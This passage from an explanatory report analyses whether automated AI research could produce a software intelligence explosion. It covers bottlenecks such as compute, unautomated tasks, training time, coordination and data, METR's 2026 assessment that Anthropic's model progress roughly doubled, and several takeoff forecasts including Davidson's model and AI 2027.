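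Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Some ideas work well in small models and poorly in large ones, or the reverse. If researchers can only find out at full scale, each test uses as much compute as a full training run. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that, in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, efficiency gains benefit experiments and full training runs equally. A developer can run a larger experiment on the same hardware, but the training run it is meant to represent grows in the same proportion.

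Researchers can already predict some aspects of large models from very small ones. If they could do this reliably at a thousandth of the full scale, they could run a thousand informative experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It would speed up research, perhaps a lot, but would not remove the limit on its pace. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

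*TasteVal* (2026) provides some evidence that they might. It measures research taste, the judgement involved in choosing experiments, and expresses each AI system's taste as a multiplier on computing power. Since GPT-5.2, this multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points that systems gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. The AI Futures Project had assumed about 8 points per doubling in its forecasting model. With the faster rate, improvements in taste alone produce ever-faster doublings of research speed in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%.

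The 88% figure holds only within that model, and only if the recent rate continues throughout the forecast. The measurement is still relevant to the disagreement, because if taste multiplies the value of each experiment and keeps improving, the compute bottleneck is much weaker than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

Even with unlimited experiments, people could hold up the loop if AI can do only part of the research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the total speed-up when only some of a job gets faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific research. If AI does a fraction f of the work S times faster, the whole job gets 1/(1 − f + f/S) times faster.

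If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole runs only about 9 times faster, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. If 99% does, the whole runs about 50 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the total speed-up could not exceed 10 times in the first case and 100 times in the second. In the 90% case, making the AI another ten times faster would raise the total speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while automating half of the remaining work would raise it from 9.2 to about 17.

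This arithmetic is useful, but it keeps the automated share fixed as AI improves and assumes that doing more of the other tasks can't compensate for slow ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate factor, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. The same share and productivity can then lead to quite different results in drug development and software design.

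Tadepalli's model includes all three factors, treats efficiency and capability separately, and lets the share of tasks that are automated grow. Its main result is that whichever of efficiency and capability improves more slowly sets the pace. This follows from two limits on how much research a company can do.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is one limit on how much it can speed up research. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the other 10%, so ten times as many people work on each remaining task. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, research output can rise at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If they can partly substitute, abundant AI work makes up for some of the missing human work and the limit is higher. The limit is 100-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value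 of 0.61.

Efficiency sets the other ceiling, since research output can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to another 9,000. It can't do more than ten times the research of its human staff, even if AI can perform almost every task. Tadepalli's two returns, given earlier, measure how quickly research effort raises these ceilings.

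No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates the capability ceiling indirectly. He uses the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then uses the 96 tasks in METR's test to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks.

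With these assumptions, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do 10% of the work, one doubling reduces their share to 4% and the next to 1.6%. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from more computing power, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli therefore counts only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to software. At the recent pace, that would still reduce the human share from 10% to about 3% in a year.

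Because the human share is shrinking this quickly, unautomated tasks look like a smaller obstacle than efficiency, as they did in most of Tadepalli's simulations. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the central estimate of the capability returns falls from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above 1.

The weak point is using task length to measure difficulty. Some research tasks may take a person only a few hours and still be beyond an AI system that can finish much longer ones. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If even a small group of essential tasks remains unautomated, the human share stops shrinking and the capability ceiling stops rising. The estimate of 3.45 would then be of very little use, because it comes from years when the share was falling.

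The model also always leaves people some share of the tasks, however small, so it can't show what would happen if AI did all of them. And if AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task. Because of these two omissions, the simulations could understate the chance of an explosion. In a separate model by Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues cite, growth can become explosive despite hard-to-automate tasks if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

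### Training time and the size of the workforce

Some steps take time even when AI does all the work and hardware is plentiful. Training is probably the longest. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and a developer has to train a new model from scratch to get the full benefit of a better design or pre-training method. The previous generation of AI does the research until the run finishes.

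In the earlier 17-month example, every doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months. If each doubling needed its own three-month training run, the nine doublings would take about 29 months, and the pace would stop increasing at the third. The delay would matter less if researchers found several improvements during one run and put them all into the next. Progress could then accelerate because each run could bring a larger jump than the last, but better AI researchers would still arrive only every three months.

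Developers have two main ways around this. They can keep improving the same model through post-training, which doesn't require a new pre-training run. They can also make training more efficient, so that the next system needs less of it. If training becomes twice as efficient, a three-month run to a given level of capability takes six weeks. But the developer can use that gain either to shorten the run or to train a better model in the original three months, and a faster loop needs both shorter runs and better models.

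Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training and more efficient training can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI progress overall. Ord expects there to be a minimum generation time. If it is a few months, an explosion that depends on new base models could not happen in days or weeks, but very large gains would still be possible over two or three years.

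Research may also be hard to divide among so many workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double that productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install and test them, and then use the results to find the next ones.

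The standard growth equation allows for some of this through λ, but if λ is constant, a large enough workforce can still make progress at any speed. Trammell's version adds a ceiling that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and the software Anthropic developed to coordinate teams of AI agents.

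In the earlier example, a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. With λ at 0.5, progress is about 100 times faster under the standard equation. If the company can usefully coordinate only 50,000 researchers at once, progress is 5 times faster, and the rest add nothing until the coordination tools improve.

The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. So even a reliable estimate that r is above 1 would not establish whether an explosion would happen, because past data come from a period when progress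 was usually limited more by the number of researchers than by the ability to coordinate them.

Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research can't be split into parallel work without limit. One is that experiments contain steps that depend on earlier steps. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but each experiment finishes sooner only if something, such as a faster chip, speeds up its sequence of steps. The other is that researchers can't try every possibility at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

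The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they have different plans and learn from one another's results. AI has advantages over people here because new copies of a system can start with everything the others know, and they can exchange code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, though the number would still be finite.

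Copies of the same system also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied, perhaps even more so than human teams. Better judgement would help too, because smarter researchers can speed up progress without any increase in their number.

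Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that the timing depends on how much additional AI agents speed up research, which has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

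### Data and slow feedback

AI systems also need data to learn from, which until recently was mostly internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Useful expert examples may also run out, because people may struggle to write them for a system that is already better than they are.

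There are two main replies to the concern that slow growth in data will hold back progress. First, Cunningham and colleagues cite research arguing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, faster software progress would itself make up for the slow growth in data. Second, developers can have AI systems produce their own training material. A system attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and the system learns from its successful attempts. Recent AI progress in mathematics and programming has relied heavily on this method.

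It works best when checking is quick, cheap and reliable, as it is in much of AI research. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, testing an idea may take slow, expensive laboratory work, and the results are often ambiguous. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than to stop those improvements from carrying over to other fields.

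Ord isn't sure that current methods, even with unlimited computing power, would produce systems that excel at work whose quality no algorithm can judge. AI could become vastly more efficient while remaining worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities might include finding changes that raise a score on an AI research benchmark, while broad ones are useful across the economy. The loop could greatly accelerate narrow capabilities but have much less effect on broad ones.

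The gap could also weaken the loop, because some problems in AI research have no score. AI might become extremely good at tuning a training process but improve only slowly at proposing a new kind of model, whose advantages may not appear until long after the first tests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress could then stall once AI runs out of improvements it can find by optimisation.

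## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The published figures for AI's contribution to research at Anthropic differ widely, but they measure different things and could all be right. AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, according to the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

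| Quantity | Question | Latest figure for Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of code | How much of the code does AI write? | More than 80% |
| Individual productivity | How much more can one person do with AI? | About 12 times as much, by staff's own estimates |
| Acceleration of the laboratory | How much faster are its models improving than in an earlier period? | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
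| Self-sustaining acceleration | Would progress keep speeding up with no more people or hardware? | No direct measurement |

### Code and automated tasks

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. An 80% share could mean that people have handed over work that used to fill most of their day, or that AI is writing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

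Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output may not have grown as much. But METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) found that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher can produce, under every standard economic model he tried.

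The formula from the discussion of experiment compute can be used to estimate how much an increase in code raises research output. Suppose coding and other research work can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and coding has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one half, output rises 2.8-fold.

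Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The biggest weakness is probably the assumption about quality. When code becomes easier to write, people use it for less valuable things. If half of the new code adds nothing, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and with a weight of one third, research output rises only 1.6-fold.

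Anthropic's other automation figure, the 26% of research and development work that AI completed in August with only high-level supervision, has a similar limitation. If those tasks would have taken 26% of people's time, and people now spend that time on everything else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. So if AI has roughly doubled the pace, much of its effect must come from helping people with work they still direct closely.

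### Researchers' own estimates

Surveys can cover all of a researcher's work, but people find it hard to say how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR expected a gap like this because someone who can do a task 3 times as fast may spend the time saved on less important tasks.

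In answer to identically worded questions, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The answers were broadly consistent with one another but could still be inaccurate, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their 12-fold estimate is twice what they had estimated a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5. Both estimates came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and because individual gains don't carry over directly to the whole company.

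Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a thought experiment to show how large an earlier claim of a fourfold gain is. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour without burning out. This speedup would have to apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The author thought a gain this large was very unlikely, but would have expected advanced AI much sooner if it were real.

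Even a real 12-fold gain would not make a laboratory 12 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Ho and Whitfill gave labour a weight of about one third in AI research and compute the other two thirds. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 and compute is fixed, 12 times as much labour raises research output about 2.3-fold, six times as much raises it 1.8-fold, and twice as much raises it 1.26-fold.

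The Slack polls are therefore compatible with a lab moving about twice as fast, but they aren't strong evidence for it, because different weights or a different elasticity would give quite different answers.

One Anthropic researcher interviewed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recalls that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress, and surveys of individual productivity would not capture that effect.

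### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR therefore tried to measure the pace of the whole laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data that no outside group had seen. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They didn't ask to test those models themselves.

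METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team wasn't unanimous. Beforehand, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends so much on growth in computing power. thezvi quotes METR's account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

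The most important public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1, which would leave very little acceleration to explain, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

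Including models from every developer reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its own scores could be the better guide. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

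Estimates of the speedup depend heavily on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of about 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied that model. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer internal models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump around the Mythos model and otherwise no change in the trend. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible. People outside a laboratory may therefore notice an acceleration months after it begins.

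### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, which suggests that software progress accelerated by more than the benchmark index did. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in AI time horizons to software. If the same share applied to Anthropic's index before October 2025, and progress from other sources continued at the same pace, software progress must have become almost three times as fast for the index to grow 1.9 times as fast. This calculation is rough because the index may not behave like the time horizon. METR had access to estimates of algorithmic progress that would help check it, but Anthropic redacted them.

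METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Anthropic's staff did not agree among themselves on the figure. METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The growth in AI use over the same period is one reason to credit AI, and METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling. But hiring grew too, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A slow baseline would make the acceleration look larger even if AI had become no more useful.

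So far, AI has mostly contributed to AI research by helping human researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Because the self-improvement loop still depends on people, the equations for full automation don't yet apply.

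METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data that could stop further progress within the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic estimates of how much a shortage of experiments would slow research, because Anthropic appears to have used much more AI labour without hitting such a limit.

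This is weak evidence, though. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and said it wasn't confident in its final view. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, which it wouldn't be in a software intelligence explosion.

### How far to trust the assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, but it couldn't reveal what the material was.

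According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark calculation but have to rely on METR's account for much of the rest. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

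METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its AI models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

The benchmarks consist of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more slowly at open-ended work. Anthropic's models also increasingly score close to the maximum, which leaves less room to measure further gains. But METR noted that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some measures had recently begun to rise even faster. The true acceleration could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

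### Anthropic's own reports

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

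In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Describing that as "about 2" would have been more informative than saying it was below 2.

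METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

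Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further than METR's review. thezvi quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The two claims differ somewhat because the review concerns the models of mid-July, while Cotra was responding to the evidence available in November.

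Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the sources of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

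Claims from August and September that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling therefore need updating, at least for Anthropic. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is now METR's central estimate rather than a possibility near the top of the range, though the result doesn't prove that the pace has doubled.

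### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

AI can make a laboratory twice as fast without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose it doubles the laboratory's research output once and then stops getting more useful. If β is 1, software at first improves twice as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and the boost fades as software approaches twice the quality it would otherwise have had. The faster pace lasts only if AI keeps getting better at research.

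Cunningham and colleagues built their economic model to measure whether this feedback is strong enough. Two of them explain in a note for METR that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback, while others use it only for fully autonomous growth or growth faster than an exponential. They focus on the strength of the loop, which must be above 1 for self-sustaining acceleration if β is 1.

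The most uncertain link in their model is how much a more capable AI system raises the rate of algorithmic progress. They suggest values for each link but call these a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence that an acceleration would die out because data or compute ran short, or because the gains were limited to narrow research tasks. They also could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper lists figures that AI companies could publish to narrow the uncertainty.

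The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but argues that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues this partly because progress gets harder over time, so even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to stop progress from slowing. As of 27 September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

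Naam's claim implies that the loop's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, compared with a threshold of 1. Making software 10% better would then raise research output by only about 1% to 2%.

Suppose that people and hardware alone would improve software by 10% over some period, and that the feedback loop has a strength of 0.2, meaning each improvement in software leads to another one-fifth as large. The 10% improvement then adds another 2%, which adds another 0.4%, and so on. The total is about 12.5%, so the loop makes progress 1.25 times as fast.

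More generally, let g be the growth rate that people and hardware would sustain alone, and let s be the strength of the loop. With β at 1, growth is steady when research output rises as fast as software quality. Software's growth rate then equals g plus s times that same growth rate, which works out to g/(1 − s), so the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). This multiple grows without limit as s approaches 1, which is why acceleration becomes self-sustaining once s exceeds 1.

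Naam's strengths of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. The table shows the reverse calculation, from speed to strength, for METR's range, with 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Speed-up due to AI | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
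| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

Naam's estimate fits the low end of METR's range but not the middle. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, the loop probably has to become a little more than twice as strong to sustain itself, rather than 5 to 10 times. Naam also didn't have the scores of the unreleased models when he wrote, and they are a large part of the evidence that Anthropic has sped up. He had warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

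This comparison is weak evidence because the formula assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. If the acceleration came partly from staff taking up AI tools for the first time, some of it will fade, and the loop is weaker than the table suggests. AI systems also became better at research partly because developers trained them with more compute, and that contribution would disappear if the stock of hardware stopped growing. But if software progress has sped up by more than the benchmark index, the loop could be stronger than the table suggests.

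All the strengths in the table are below 1, which is consistent with Naam's view that the loop can't yet sustain itself. But they apply to a laboratory where people still direct most of the research. The strength should rise as AI takes over more tasks. After full automation, it would depend on the returns to research effort, r, and current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Because the effect is nonlinear, progress could speed up a lot before the loop reaches the threshold. In this model, raising the loop's strength from 0.44 to 0.6 would increase AI's multiplier on the old pace of progress from 1.8 to 2.5. At 0.8, the multiplier would be 5.

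## How long a software-driven takeoff would last

Anthropic's self-improvement loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, so every forecast of how long a software-driven takeoff would last is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Most central estimates range from a few months to about three years. Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters define the start and end of the takeoff differently.

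### Davidson's forecast from 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 model ranks AI systems by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power for training. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every job would need between 10 and a billion times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of jobs, most likely about 10,000 times. His model then calculates how quickly investment, better chips and AI's own research would close that gap. Its central result is about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

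Davidson gave a rougher estimate of 1 to 12 months for the next period, from AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as a professional to AI that greatly surpasses professionals at it. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, and software was already doubling in quality about once a year.

Davidson illustrated this with a calculation. If 20,000 researchers double software quality in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that doublings would be 100 times harder by the time AI reached human level, so each would take 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained such a system could run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among those copies gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though Davidson says about a month. The calculation assumes that 100 million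 copies can usefully work at once, and Trammell's work on parallel research gives good reason to doubt that.

Davidson expected a surge in AI investment around 2034 and human-level AI in the early 2040s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and that updating his inputs moves the forecast for human-level AI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His takeoff estimate hasn't been tested in a similar way. It is also sensitive to the inputs. When Scott Alexander switched Davidson's model from its best-guess settings to its conservative ones, the explosion disappeared.

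### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which an American company automates its own research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures the scenario's takeoff from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power. People still choose most of the experiments at that point, so the measured period begins before AI research is fully automated. The paper defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human professional, at every cognitive task, is twice that person's lead over the median professional.

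They divide the takeoff into three stages. For each stage, they estimate how long people would need on fixed hardware without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work. The last column below is calculated from their central values, assuming the speed-up grows smoothly as research advances.

| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI during the stage | Time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
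| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5-fold to 25-fold | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold to 250-fold | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250-fold to 2,000-fold | 2 months |

The calculation reduces 118 years to about 10 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations, which account for the uncertainty in each input, give a median duration of about a year, from March 2027 to April 2028. The simulations also include a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the first stage takes no time.

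The speed-ups are largely judgement calls. A superhuman coder might make coding 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that software progress would be only 5 times as fast. Their 25-fold figure for the superhuman researcher relies heavily on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the same three stages would take more than four years.

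Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Most of that uncertainty comes from the last stage, which they think could take people working without AI anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years. At the top of that range, it would still take about 1,700 years with the speed-ups in the table. The forecast therefore includes a substantial chance that software progress alone would not produce superintelligence in any useful length of time, which is easy to miss if you look only at the headline figure of one year.

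### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025. The new model starts from an "automated coder", which can replace a project's entire coding staff and is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance within three years, so his median is between one and three years.

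The model gave 26% and 43% with his inputs. He raised these figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour might move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

The new model forecasts a slower takeoff because it estimates the strength of the loop differently. The old forecast inferred r crudely from its estimate for the first stage, then used r to help estimate the later stages. As a result, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. The new model focuses on research taste, and estimates how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. With Lifland's central inputs and only taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

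But the uncertainty is large. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the old forecast. If taste improves at the faster rate that *TasteVal* measured, doublings get shorter in most simulations, and much of the case for a slower takeoff disappears.

The new model also lets computing power grow, so a loop that fades after full automation can still reach superintelligence a few years later instead of stalling for decades. Extremely short and extremely long takeoffs both become less likely.

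In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the time that training runs take to its model, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Preliminary results on research taste had the opposite effect because they led Lifland to assume faster improvement. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, manually narrowed the range for how long it would take to go from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. He thought hardware automation would make more than five years quite unlikely. He also imposed a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations to allow for slow steps missing from the model.

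In the December version, early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the old forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link is real. Takeoff could also be extremely fast if human-level AI arrives late, because developers will have had longer to accumulate computing power and the first systems may have a lot of room to become more efficient.

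### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress AI could make in a short period rather than how long it would take to reach superintelligence. They assume that AI research has already been fully automated and that hardware stays fixed. They measure progress in years at the recent overall pace, which included gains from more computing power. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

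AI 2027, by contrast, seems to fit 118 years into 10 months, though most of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different units. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 years are for a fixed group of people who find each improvement harder than the last, while the recent pace depended on a rapidly growing workforce. In the growth equation with β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, a fixed workforce would double software quality only about eight times in 118 years. At the recent pace, those eight doublings would take about three years. This conversion is rough, because Kokotajlo and Lifland made their own assumptions about diminishing returns.

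### Forecasts without a numerical model

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would soon match or surpass the best experts in every field. He expects this by 2030 and considers it plausible in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

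Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems. By the autumn of 2026, he writes, it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends less on those abilities, because companies mainly want methods that work and don't need a deep theory of why they work.

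He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers knew about attention, its central component, before a 2017 paper introduced the design. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that connects existing ideas might therefore find many improvements that people have missed.

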